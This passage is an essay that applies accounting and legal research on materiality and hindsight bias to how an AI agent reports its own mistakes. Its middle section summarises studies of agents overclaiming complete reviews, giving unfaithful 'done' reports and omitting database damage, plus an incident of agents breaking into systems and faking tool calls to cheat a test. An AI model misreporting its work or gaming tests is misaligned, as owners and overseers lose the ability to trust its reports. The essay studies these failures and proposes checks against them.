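Another objection is that the list gives no reasons to treat a large error as immaterial, only reasons to treat a small one as material. Companies often argue that a large error is immaterial, and the SEC often agrees. In a 2006 speech that Acito and colleagues cite, an SEC accountant recognised two such cases. In one, the company roughly broke even that year, so almost any error was a huge percentage of earnings. In the other, the error affected only discontinued operations.

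*Assessing Materiality* (Munter 2022), a statement by the SEC's then acting chief accountant, partly defends this imbalance. Munter said that the larger an error is, the harder it is for qualitative factors to outweigh its size, and that companies can't necessarily apply the nine factors in reverse. An error that overstates profit by 30% doesn't become unimportant because nobody's bonus depended on it. A list that only adds reasons to report suits an agent judging its own mistakes, because the agent can't use it to excuse them. The list will probably lead to some unnecessary reports, but most of these can go into a monthly digest.

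### How managers justify calling errors immaterial

Managers have good reason to judge an error immaterial. If an error in past accounts is material, the company must restate them and file a Form 8-K warning investors not to rely on the old ones. If it is immaterial, the company can revise the old figures without that warning or record the whole correction in the current year. So even this entry on the SEC's fixed list depends on a judgment by the people who made the error.

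Acito and colleagues studied 108 cases from 2009 to 2015 in which a company had judged an error immaterial and the SEC asked why. In the 76 cases where the company compared the error with earnings, the median error in the worst-affected period was 23.7% of earnings. In three-quarters of those cases it was at least 7.9%, above the traditional 5% threshold for materiality.

The managers didn't appear to hide these percentages. Acito and colleagues calculated the effect of each error themselves and found that companies were no more likely to leave out the badly affected quarters or years than the others. The bias showed in the managers' explanations, which often argued that a percentage looked large only because earnings were unusually low in that period. Managers made this claim about 69 periods. In 12 of them (17%), the earnings or cash flow in question was at least as high as its average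 over the previous three years, and the company was not close to breaking even. Comparing each period with the ones just before and after it raised the share of doubtful claims to 26%. The SEC did not challenge any of these claims.

About half of the companies discussed all nine factors. Those that discussed only some most often left out whether the item could be measured precisely. This was also the factor that companies most often admitted counted against them. About 40% of companies conceded that at least one factor pointed towards materiality and still concluded that the error was immaterial. In eight cases, the company admitted that the error had increased managers' pay.

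The SEC questioned the reasoning in 17 of the 108 cases, openly disagreed in seven and refused to accept the company's conclusion in three. It was more likely to challenge a company that admitted that one of the nine factors applied. The number of challenges is small, but if the pattern is real, companies benefit from admitting less. An owner could easily teach her agent to admit less by questioning only the mistakes it describes frankly.

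These companies knew the SEC would read their explanations, and they may have improved their reasoning after it asked, so the study probably shows managers at their most careful. It found limited evidence of manipulation, and many of the large errors may have been unimportant.

### When pay depends on the answer

SEC staff were more worried by 2022. Munter reported that some of the analyses they saw seemed biased towards finding errors immaterial. He listed damage to a company's reputation, lawsuits and clawbacks, which make executives return pay based on wrong figures, among the possible causes of bias. The less conspicuous kind of restatement, for errors that were immaterial to the earlier accounts, had grown from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Munter acknowledged that better accounting could explain some or all of this growth, because companies with good controls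 make fewer serious errors.

He also described arguments that had not persuaded the staff. Some companies claimed that investors ignored the part of the accounts that was wrong. Others pointed out that many companies had made the same error, or that it was unintentional. Intent may be evidence that an error is material, but it doesn't follow that a lack of intent is evidence that it isn't.

The SEC's 2022 clawback rule reduces the incentive to label an error immaterial for convenience. In *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?*, Trotter (2025) writes that executives can lose pay even when a company corrects an immaterial error, and argues that Congress never authorised this. SEC commissioner Peirce (2022) objected that the agency had not backed up its concerns about how companies chose between the two kinds of restatement, and that taking back pay was the wrong remedy for misjudged materiality.

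The rule shows how to separate a judgment about importance from the reward for making it. If executives lose the same amount under either label, their pay gives them no reason to prefer one, though they may still gain by not correcting the error at all. A developer who lowers an agent's score for mistakes it reports as important, but not for mistakes it logs as trivial, rewards it for calling them trivial. The score should instead depend on the mistake itself and fall further if the agent conceals it.

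### The agent's own $900 mistake

In the subscriptions case, the agent missed a cancellation date and cost the firm $900. At least two of the nine factors apply: the loss is an exact amount, and leaving it out would make the agent's work look better to anyone who scores it. If the owner had told the agent never to miss a cancellation date, the omission would also hide a failure to meet her target. If this was the third miss since spring, the omission would hide a trend. The agent should therefore tell the owner about the mistake, even though the loss is small.

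The SEC staff's leniency about clerical errors concerns the cost of *correcting* them, so it doesn't justify an agent's failure to report one. The staff give a missed supplier invoice, which is quite like a missed cancellation, as an example of an error that a company need not always correct. The owner may sensibly decide not to spend $2,000 of staff time trying to recover $900, but she can't make that decision unless the agent tells her about the error, which takes one line.

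The agent presumably missed the date by accident, but leaving that out of the monthly summary to look better would be deliberate. It also wouldn't help the agent to point out that other agents miss dates.

As with the misread date format, the $900 may understate the problem. Munter notes that managers assessing a weakness in a company's controls have to consider the errors it could have caused, not just the one that occurred. An agent with no system of reminders could just as easily have let the $40,000 contract renew by accident.

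### Whether AI agents report their own failures

Several studies from 2026 compare what AI agents reported about their work with records of what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as checking a payment service before its release. All the files fit within each model's context window. The instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, and did not encourage it to cheat or conceal anything.

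An agent counted as having read a file if it saw even one line found only in that file. Even by this very generous test, agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). The files also contained planted defects, to test whether incomplete reviews missed anything important.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saw part of every file | 366 | 32% |
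| It skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

The reports were therefore misleading in 80% of the incomplete reviews. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete, while users who were falsely told it was complete had no reason to look again.

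These rates probably don't apply to easier work. Smyth and colleagues made a thorough review demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. The user had asked how the agent scoped its review, so the agent did not have to work out whether she would care about the skipped files. The study is therefore better evidence about whether agents answer honestly than about how well they judge importance.

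In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work instead of a designed test. They randomly sampled conversations between software developers and agents, and checked 435 of the agents' reports against the records of the work. They found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in 162 reports (37%), and two or more such claims in 100 of those.

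Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done," though the developer's request was still unfinished. Another reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version. Someone who saw only the passing tests or the health check would have had little reason to doubt either report.

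Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved. This doesn't prove that agents usually err in their own favor, because a user will complain if a "finished" program doesn't work but may not if it works better than the agent said. Some errors brought the agent no obvious benefit. For example, one agent reported 14 outstanding tasks when there were ten.

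Agents can also fail to report at all. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents database tasks with hidden dangers, such as clearing out test data stored near a company's real data. The agents ran on six small open-weight models, and most trials allowed them 15 turns to finish and report. A program measured the damage by comparing the database before and after each trial, rather than relying on the agent's account.

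Agents failed to give a usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials where they caused any. Most of these failures, 17% of all damaging trials, happened because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. That rate is far below those in the other two studies, but the scoring program accepted some misleading reports, so the true figure could be much higher. The comparison does show that agents that don't report an accident are often not concealing it.

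### Motive, error and running out of time

An agent that runs out of turns before it reports needs turns reserved for reporting, not training in honesty. The software that runs it can stop new work before the last few turns and require a report. If the agent still doesn't write one, the software can send the owner a list of the agent's changes, with a warning that nobody has explained them. These steps would have helped with most of the missing reports in the database study, and they don't rely on the agent's judgment.

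When an agent misreports by mistake, the remedy is to check its report. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place had real evidence of success, and a general instruction to be honest might not have changed what it reported. Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, that compares each claim in a report with the records, using the kinds of mistake they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same underlying model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In the subscriptions case, a second program could compare the cancellation dates in the contracts with the dates on which the agent acted.

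A tendency to hide failures is harder to remove, because training may have produced it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the people or programs grading a model's work may score a confident report of success higher than an honest report of a gap. Training would then reward the false claim, much as a bonus rewards a manager for a convenient error. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model nearly always finished them, so that claiming to have finished earned the same reward as finishing. The difference would then appear only on longer tasks. Having graders check the records would help in the first case, and training on tasks the model often can't complete would help in the second. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

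OpenAI has tried training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in Smyth and colleagues' study came out after OpenAI introduced this method, and their reports were still misleading in 94% of incomplete reviews. The study doesn't show how they would have behaved without the training, but the method hasn't solved the problem.

Some behaviour is difficult to explain as error or lack of time. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to inspect the transcripts. A second program that checks an agent's reports is therefore useful only if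 the agent can't alter the records that the program reads.

An owner can check for self-serving bias by comparing how her agent reports its own mistakes with how it reports similar mistakes by others. Suppose it reports nearly every $900 error a supplier makes but only half of its own. If the errors are equally easy to notice and the agent has equal time to report them, neither carelessness nor a shortage of turns explains the difference. None of the three studies made this comparison, so they show that agents often misreport their work but not how often they do so because the work is their own.

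## Whether competent judges agree on what is material

An agent with no reason to hide its mistakes would still need a way to tell which ones matter, because honest people with nothing to gain disagree about that. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues on a fictional maker of coffee machines, two auditors connected the corrected wage costs with the company's recent expansion, but one judged the correction material and the other couldn't decide.

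### What the experiments found

In 1982 Holstrum and Messier reviewed three decades of research on materiality and concluded that it offered few definite lessons for auditors. *The Construction of an Expert System to Make Materiality Judgments* (Steinbart, 1984) quotes this conclusion and summarizes experiments that help explain it. Pattillo gave questionnaires to more than 700 people and found less agreement among auditors than among bankers, financial analysts or financial executives. Firth also found the least agreement among auditors, who reached no consensus in about a third of his cases. Lewis found that auditors from four firms had significantly different thresholds for disclosing a possible loss from a lawsuit.

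Partners in the same firm can disagree as well. In 1979 Moriarity and Barron gave partners of a large accounting firm summary accounts for 30 invented companies and asked them to set an overall materiality level for each. Five partners completed the task, and only two agreed on a majority of the cases. Four relied mainly on net income and the fifth on total assets. Some had mostly audited businesses and others nonprofit organisations. The sample is small, but different employers can't explain the disagreement because all five worked for the same firm.

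Steinbart points out that many early experiments combined two questions, whether an item was material and how the company should disclose it, so auditors who agreed that a lawsuit was important might still have given different answers. But when Messier asked the two questions separately, auditors from large and smaller firms still disagreed about materiality.

*A Meta-Analysis Of Empirical Materiality Studies* (Vance, 2011) combined 42 American studies covering 14,033 decisions by 6,762 people and found an average materiality threshold of 8.52% of net income. It built on *A review and integration of empirical research on materiality* (Messier, Martinov-Bennie and Eilifsen, 2005), which summarised the research without combining its numbers.

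| Group | Average threshold | Vance's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, controllers and board members | 7.00% | 1.05% to 17.38% |
| Lawyers and judges | 7.66% | 2.00% to 13.00% |
| Investment bankers, analysts and others | 7.77% | 4.00% to 20.00% |
| Auditors | 9.18% | 2.24% to 26.37% |
| Bankers and credit managers | 10.76% | 4.00% to 20.00% |

Average thresholds are fairly close across professions, but the range within each profession is wide. Some of that range comes from differences between the cases. The average threshold was 4.32% for bribes and 15.20% for leases, and a person who is stricter about bribes is applying a qualitative factor. But Vance worked with averages for subsets of participants, which hide disagreement within each subset. His figures therefore show that thresholds vary a great deal, but not how much two people would disagree about the same case.

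Materiality thresholds that researchers inferred from real accounts and audit records averaged 11.76%, compared with 7.52% in experiments. The difference was not statistically significant, but Vance wonders whether people give stricter answers to a researcher than they would under pressure from a client.

Two auditors can also disagree because they use different methods. Brennan and Gray (2005), in *The Impact of Materiality*, describe a company that understates its income by $10 million a year for three years, where any error of $30 million or more is material. An auditor who looks at each year separately finds no material error in any of the three. An auditor who looks at the accumulated error finds that it becomes material in the third year. When the company reverses the whole amount in the fourth year, the first auditor finds a $30 million error and the second finds none. Auditors and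 regulators accepted both methods at the time. An owner can prevent such a dispute by telling her agent whether to judge a recurring overcharge by each month's amount or by the year's total.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose two managers separately review the same 100 matters, and each picks ten that the owner should hear about.

| | Second manager reports | Second manager leaves out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
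| First manager reports | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First manager leaves out | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 matters, which sounds impressive. But two people who each picked ten matters at random would also agree on most of them. They would both report a given matter 1% of the time (10% × 10%) and both leave it out 81% of the time (90% × 90%), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

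κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. A kappa of 0.33 describes these managers better than 88% agreement does, because they agree on only four of the 16 matters that at least one of them would report. If each had picked 50 matters and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would be 0.76. Most matters an agent encounters are trivial, so raw agreement will usually look high.

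Some older results are hard to interpret for this reason. Steinbart cites a 1982 study in which Mayper found only 45% consensus across accounting firms about the importance of weaknesses in companies' controls. If 45% is the share of matching answers, it is below the 50% expected by chance with two equally common answers, but well above the 10% expected with ten.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish disagreement about the threshold for reporting from disagreement about which matters are more important. If one manager would report price rises above $1,000 and the other only those above $2,000, they disagree about every rise in between but rank all the rises in the same order. The owner can settle this by choosing an amount. She couldn't reconcile Moriarity and Barron's partners so easily, because one of them measured importance against a different figure.

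### The thresholds auditors actually set

Auditors' actual materiality thresholds are usually confidential. *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) uses thresholds from documents that the eight largest accounting firms gave the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, for inspections between 2005 and 2015. It covers 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 companies. The most common threshold was 5% of pre-tax income, but many auditors chose other percentages, used revenue or assets instead, or adjusted the income figure first.

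Differences in companies' income, revenue and assets explained about 90% of the variation in auditors' dollar thresholds. The weight of each measure also changed with the company's circumstances, such as its financial performance, so auditors weren't simply applying a 5% rule. But any sensible auditor sets a much higher threshold for a giant company than for a small one, so size would explain most of the variation even if two auditors would choose quite different amounts for the same company. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how often auditors agree, and the data can't show this because each company normally has only one auditor.

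Auditors who used pre-tax income set thresholds within a fairly narrow range. Christensen and colleagues cite an average of 5.31% from this research, with a standard deviation of 1.24 percentage points. These figures aren't directly comparable with Vance's, which use net income and mostly concern individual items, but they suggest that auditors agree more when they set an overall threshold under their firm's guidance than when they judge individual items in an experiment.

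The remaining differences have consequences. Choudhary and colleagues found that auditors with thresholds near the top of the normal range worked fewer hours and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, clients had to restate their accounts more often. The regulator chose which audits to inspect partly based on suspected problems, so the results may not apply to all audits.

Some variation in materiality thresholds is a sensible response to risk. *The association between European materiality estimates and client integrity, national culture* (2001) describes a study of 181 auditors in seven countries, each of whom set a threshold for a client that their firm had rated high or low for integrity. The auditors set lower thresholds for the clients with low ratings. An owner might similarly want to hear about smaller problems with a supplier she has reason to distrust.

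### What investors think, and what courts decide

Auditors are supposed to predict what investors would consider important, so asking investors might settle auditors' disagreements. Christensen and colleagues asked the professional investors in their main experiment to choose a materiality threshold for the invented company. Those who had seen an auditor's threshold chose $28.58 million on average, or 9.84% of pre-tax income, nearly twice the traditional 5%.

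I wouldn't treat 10% as the investors' true threshold. The scale ran from $0 to $58 million, and the average answer fell almost exactly in the middle, where people with no firm opinion might place theirs. Investors chose $26.06 million on average after seeing a 4% threshold and $31.74 million after seeing a 10% threshold. The group shown 4% tended to rate it as slightly too high, yet chose a threshold of about 9% themselves.

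Brennan and Gray describe research by Kinney, Burgstahler and Martin, who found that small earnings surprises had disproportionately large effects on a company's share price. Investors may therefore react to differences well below the thresholds they choose in a survey.

Surveys can also test whether investors agree with judges about what is material. Courts often dismiss claims about vague, optimistic corporate statements, known as puffery, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Padfield (2007), in *Is Puffery Material to Investors?*, surveyed investors about statements that courts had ruled immaterial for this reason. Depending on the statement, 33% to 84% of the investors considered it material.

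A later experiment supports the courts. According to its author's summary in Mondaq's *Puffery Statements and Investor Relations*, puffery did not affect investors' decisions in most cases. The two results are compatible, because a person can consider a statement important and still make the same investment. Padfield's question is closer to the *TSC* test, which doesn't require a fact to change the decision. But survey respondents lose nothing by calling a statement important, so his percentages may be too high.

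Judges nevertheless decide many materiality questions without a trial. The law firm Faruqi & Faruqi cites a count by Bainbridge and Gulati of 91 securities cases that courts decided on a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case. In 64, the court ruled for the defendants on materiality. Some of those claims were probably weak, so the count doesn't show that the judges were wrong. But under *TSC*, a judge should decide materiality without a trial only when reasonable minds could not differ, and Padfield's investors did differ.

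Todd (2026) finds that courts are also inconsistent with one another in lawsuits over companies' environmental, social and governance statements. He attributes this to the lack of a principled way to account for context, such as whether a statement was voluntary or mandatory and whether it was general or specific.

### Whether a disputed test can guide an agent

Vance (2022), in *A Meta Analysis of Materiality Studies*, observes that "reasonable implies a consensus of opinion". A sceptic can argue that, without a consensus, an agent told to report whatever a reasonable person would consider important has to choose whose opinion to follow. The lack of consensus also makes the agent hard to evaluate. If an agent made the same choices as the second manager in the example above, the first manager would conclude that it had missed six of the ten important matters and sent six needless reports.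 Nobody could tell from that score alone whether the agent was incompetent or had sided with the second manager.

Defenders of the test reply that most disagreement is about borderline cases. Vance's 2011 figures give this some support. His 90% interval for materiality thresholds across all the studies ran from 1.47% to 21.66% of net income, with a median of 6.78%. An error of 1% would fall below nearly all the thresholds, an error of 7% would exceed about half, and an error of 25% would exceed nearly all. Brennan and Gray describe a similar pattern in how companies classified gains from exchanging shares for debt. Companies generally treated gains below 4% of income as ordinary and gains above 10% as extraordinary, with less certainty in between.

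But the borderline range is wide, and even a large percentage doesn't always settle whether an error is material. In 1997 Enron's auditors let the company leave out $51 million of proposed corrections, although it had reported a profit of only $105 million. One defence was that unusual charges had made that year's profit too low to be a fair comparison. Acito and colleagues found managers making similar arguments about their own errors. Someone who benefits from calling an error immaterial may not find the case as clear as an outsider does.

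Borderline mistakes may also matter less. If the managers disagree about a $1,600 price rise because it is close to both their thresholds, the owner loses little whichever of them the agent follows. But the managers can also split evenly over something important. One might dismiss the notice about the data move because he doesn't know what the firm has promised a client, while the other, who made the promise, would consider the notice urgent.

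A developer can test an agent despite these disagreements. Several people could judge each test case separately, and the developer could require the agent to get nearly all the undisputed cases right. In disputed cases, the developer could check whether the agent agrees with the judges about as often as they agree with one another. The judges should give their reasons, so that a case doesn't count as borderline just because some of them didn't know a relevant fact.

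The test can also guide an agent's decision without determining the answer. An agent applying it has to consider the reader, the decisions she faces and what she already knows. Auditors often don't consider the reader. When explaining their judgment, only five of Frick and colleagues' 42 auditors mentioned the needs of the people who use the accounts. Others discussed possible fraud or weak controls. If judges are answering different questions, their disagreement is weaker evidence that the test is unclear.

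### Ways to reduce disagreement

Firm guidance appears to have the most influence on auditors. When Frick and colleagues asked auditors to rate from 1 to 7 how much various sources informed their understanding of materiality, their own firm's guidance averaged 6.19 and accounting standards averaged 4.86. Guidance probably makes auditors in the same firm judge materiality more alike, but it can leave differences between firms. Steinbart read the manuals of ten accounting firms and found that they discussed materiality in distinctly different ways. Christensen and colleagues report that more recent firm guidance allowed overall thresholds from 3% to 10% of pre-tax income, so two auditors could both comply and choose amounts that differ by a factor of three.

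Official guidance on judging materiality had mixed results. In 2017 the International Accounting Standards Board published a voluntary four-step procedure: identify information that may be material, assess its size and nature, organise it clearly, and review the accounts as a whole. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, auditors whose usual approach matched this procedure were more likely to consider both size and other factors. They were not significantly more likely to consider readers' needs, and they didn't rate the correction's materiality significantly differently from other auditors. The experiment used a single case, which was deliberately ambiguous, and did not randomly assign auditors to learn the procedure.

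A decision aid can make judgments more consistent by applying the same rules every time. Steinbart built one called AUDITPLANNER, which recommended an overall materiality level for an audit. It identified the type of company and what readers of its financial statements cared about, then chose a suitable base figure and the percentage of it to use. For example, if a company had publicly traded shares and no apparent difficulty paying its debts, the program inferred that readers were mainly interested in its current results.

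Steinbart based the program's rules on the judgment of one audit partner, partly because the software couldn't handle conflicting rules from several experts. Everyone who entered the same inputs would get the same recommendation, but only because the program used one person's approach. That consistency wouldn't show that the recommendations were right, and Steinbart acknowledged that there was no objective standard of materiality against which to test an expert.

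An aid for judging materiality needs to use more than an item's size. Steinbart describes a study by Boatsman and Robertson that tried to predict people's materiality judgments. A model that used only an item's size relative to income predicted 65% of them correctly. Adding the nature of the item and the risk of the audit raised accuracy to 84%. This suggests that the judges had more in common than their different thresholds imply, and that a short list of factors could reproduce much of their reasoning.

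None of these studies tested whether group review reduces disagreement, so the case for it rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose 80% of competent managers would report a matter. A manager chosen at random would leave it out 20% of the time, but a majority of three independently chosen managers would leave it out only 10.4% of the time. If managers were evenly split, the panel would be no more predictable than one person. Group review therefore helps most when a clear majority of managers already agree, and it helps less if the panel members all rely on the same manual or defer to the most senior person.

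Discussion can do more than voting when one panel member knows something the others don't. The manager who made the promise to the client could tell the others about it, and the owner could add it to the agent's instructions. Then the agent wouldn't need a panel the next time a supplier moved the firm's data.

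## Whether a failure to report can be judged fairly afterwards

Managers who agree beforehand about what an owner should hear may still judge her agent unfairly after something goes wrong. Courts usually consider materiality after a loss, because people rarely sue over an omission that did no harm. But courts have to decide what a reasonable investor would have thought important *before* the loss. Suppose the software agent doesn't mention the 5% chance of a product withdrawal, and the maker then withdraws the product. The owner has lost $150,000 and will find it hard to remember that the product was likely to survive.

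In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court left most disputes over materiality to a jury or trial judge, but it didn't explain how they should disregard the outcome.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how events had turned out overestimated both how likely that outcome had been and how well others could have predicted it.

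Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort's *Fraud by Hindsight* (2004) explains why hindsight bias is so hard to remove. If a software company promises a voice-recognition product in six months and misses the deadline, observers conclude that voice recognition is harder than it looked. They then assume that the managers knew this all along. Even people who could ignore the missed deadline would still believe that voice recognition is harder than it looked.

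Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias on 76 Stanford undergraduates. In the story they used, a city had to decide whether to pay someone to operate a new drawbridge through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The others heard essentially the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

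In the first group, 24% would have hired the operator, but 57% of the others found the city negligent for not hiring one. The city could therefore have made the choice that about three-quarters of the first group favoured beforehand and still lost the case.

A trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame, but the trial participants also gave higher estimates of the yearly chance of a flood. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the first group wasn't necessarily right, since people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet.

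Judges are susceptible to hindsight bias too. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes an experiment from *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001). The researchers gave 165 judges the facts of a prisoner's lawsuit, in which a trial court had penalised him for repeating a hopeless claim. They told each judge one of three invented results of his appeal, then asked which result had been most likely on the facts.

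| Result the judge learned | Chose "upheld" | Chose "cancelled" | Chose "milder penalty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty upheld | 81.5% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| Penalty cancelled | 27.8% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| Milder penalty ordered | 40.4% | 21.1% | 38.6% |

The shares of judges choosing the result they had learned add up to 172%. If learning the result had made no difference, the three rows would be roughly the same and the shares would add up to about 100%.

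Warnings don't seem to help. In the flood experiment, about half of the trial participants also heard the judge say that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to imagine how events could have gone differently. Of these, 56.0% found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who heard no warning. Kamin and Rachlinski report that offering rewards and telling people to try harder had also failed in earlier studies. Making people write down reasons something else might have happened reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. A reviewer who has been warned about hindsight knows which way to adjust her judgment but not how far, and according to NYU's *Fighting Hindsight Bias in White-Collar Investigations*, people have to know both to correct a bias.

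### When the outcome is fair evidence

A bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) argues that legal writers have often failed to distinguish hindsight bias from this rational use of outcomes as evidence.

Suppose half of all agents are careful and stay silent only about matters with a 1% chance of harm, while the other half are careless and stay silent about matters with a 10% chance. If an owner picks one unreported matter at random and finds that it did harm, she should put the odds that her agent is careless at ten to one. This inference depends on her having picked the matter at random. Among a thousand unreported matters, at least one would almost certainly do harm with either kind of agent, so she learns almost nothing about her agent from finding out that one did.

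The outcome also becomes less useful as the owner learns what the agent knew. Gulati and colleagues make this point about lawsuits. At the start, a court has little more than a failed forecast. By the trial, it has most of the evidence the managers had and can assess the forecast directly. Similarly, an owner who can read the supplier's notice can judge the risk herself.

### The "fraud by hindsight" doctrine

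American judges often dismiss securities claims as "fraud by hindsight". Judge Henry Friendly introduced the phrase in *Denny v. Barber* (1978), in which a bank's shareholders complained that it should have disclosed its bad loans and risky investments earlier. He pointed out that oil prices had since soared and New York City had fallen into a financial crisis, and that the bank could not have predicted either event better than anyone else.

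Judge Frank Easterbrook made the idea into a general rule in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990). Shareholders can't prove fraud just by comparing a company's favorable early report with its unfavorable later one. They also need facts from the time of the early report that point to fraud. In 1995 Congress added that, before shareholders could obtain the company's internal documents, they had to support a strong inference that the defendant had acted with a guilty state of mind.

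Gulati and colleagues examined whether judges were using the "fraud by hindsight" doctrine to correct for hindsight bias. The phrase appeared in 320 of 1,097 published opinions in securities class actions from 1991 to 2002. Defendants won 70% of the time when it appeared and 47% when it didn't, but judges may have used it more often when the plaintiff's case was weak.

How judges used the phrase is better evidence. More than 90% of the opinions came at the pleading stage, when the outcome is most informative because the court knows little else. More than 98% of the uses concerned the managers' state of mind, although hindsight should distort materiality more directly, because a warning sign looks more important after the event it warned of. Gulati and colleagues conclude that judges mostly use the doctrine to get rid of cases early. They also note that judges tend to trust their own impressions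 of a case and act as though hindsight affects only other people.

Courts also overlook hindsight when it helps the company. After a disaster, a company can argue that investors should have taken its vague warning seriously, because the warning now looks much clearer than it did when it was published. The same could happen with an agent's monthly digest. A line such as "supplier reviewing its product range" will look like fair notice once the supplier has dropped the product, even if no sensible owner would have stopped to read it at the time.

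Easterbrook's demand for evidence from the time of the alleged failure suits an agent well. But complaints about an agent shouldn't be dismissed before anyone looks at the evidence, because its owner can open its files immediately, while a shareholder has to win the right to see a company's documents.

### The share price as a measure of importance

Some courts measure a fact's importance by how far the share price moved when the fact became public, to avoid relying on a judge's impression. In *TSC*, the Supreme Court cited earlier decisions that had treated a fact as material if it might affect the value of the shares.

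The share price reflects the judgment of many investors with their own money at stake. So when a company admits that it overstated last year's profit, the fall in its share price is a reasonable estimate of how much investors cared, provided no other important news came out at the same time.

The method works badly for risks. Suppose a share trades at $100 and the company hides a 5% chance of an event that would cost $30 a share. Disclosing the risk should have lowered the price by about $1.50. When the event happens, the price falls by $30. A court that measures the importance of the hidden risk by the $30 fall will overstate it by a factor of 20.

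A price that doesn't move can also mislead. The news may have leaked earlier, or investors may have missed it, as they seem to have missed the changes to filings described in *Lazy Prices*.

An agent's reports have no market price, so the nearest equivalent is what the owner does when she finds out. If she learns that a supplier has moved her data abroad and immediately changes suppliers, the move was probably important to her. But her reaction to the product withdrawal is a reaction to losing $150,000, so it is weak evidence of what she would have done if she had been told of a 5% risk.

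### Ten failures in a thousand

Suppose an agent stays silent about 1,000 matters in a year, each with a 1% chance of costing the owner $900. The expected loss is $9 per matter. If each report would take $25 of the owner's time, the agent is right to stay silent every time, even if a report would always prevent the loss. Reporting everything would take $25,000 of her time to save about $9,000.

About ten of these matters will still go wrong. The chance that none will is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so even an agent that never makes a mistake will almost certainly appear to have made some. A reviewer who looks only at those ten, and not at the other 990, will see $9,000 in losses that $250 worth of reports could have prevented, without seeing that nobody could have known which ten to report.

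Hindsight can lead her to the wrong conclusion even if it distorts her estimates only slightly. At these prices, the agent should report a matter if the chance of harm is above $25 / $900, or 2.8%. If knowing the outcome makes a 1% risk look like 3%, she will conclude that the agent should have reported all ten.

Her complaints will go to the developer, since liability can't deter the agent itself. If the developer pays only for harmful omissions, it will want the agent to report everything, just as a company that fears lawsuits would want to disclose everything. Reporting everything would save the developer $9,000 here. Kamin and Rachlinski predict that people who expect courts to judge them in hindsight will spend too much on precautions.

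### Language models as reviewers

An owner could ask a second AI model to review what the agent didn't report, but there is little direct evidence on whether current models have hindsight bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes a hindsight experiment with 90 everyday situations. The models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, estimated the probability of an outcome before learning that it had happened. In separate conversations, they learned the outcome and reconstructed the earlier estimate, sometimes with instructions to ignore the outcome.

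Only one of the study's 45 main tests, which covered several biases, found an effect larger than the minimum Jhang had defined in advance as meaningful. That test measured how well gpt-oss-120b confirmed an outcome it had just been given, which isn't hindsight bias. However, the study mainly tested whether asking a model for several estimates reduces bias, so these results don't rule out hindsight bias in the models. Jhang also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found shifts consistent with hindsight when models compared clinical timelines.

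A model's assurance that it ignored the outcome is weak evidence that it did. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models that compared pairs of answers often changed their verdicts because of irrelevant details, such as where an answer supposedly came from, without mentioning those details in their explanations. The models in that study are old. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that several other biases affected models less when they reasoned before judging, but it didn't test hindsight bias.

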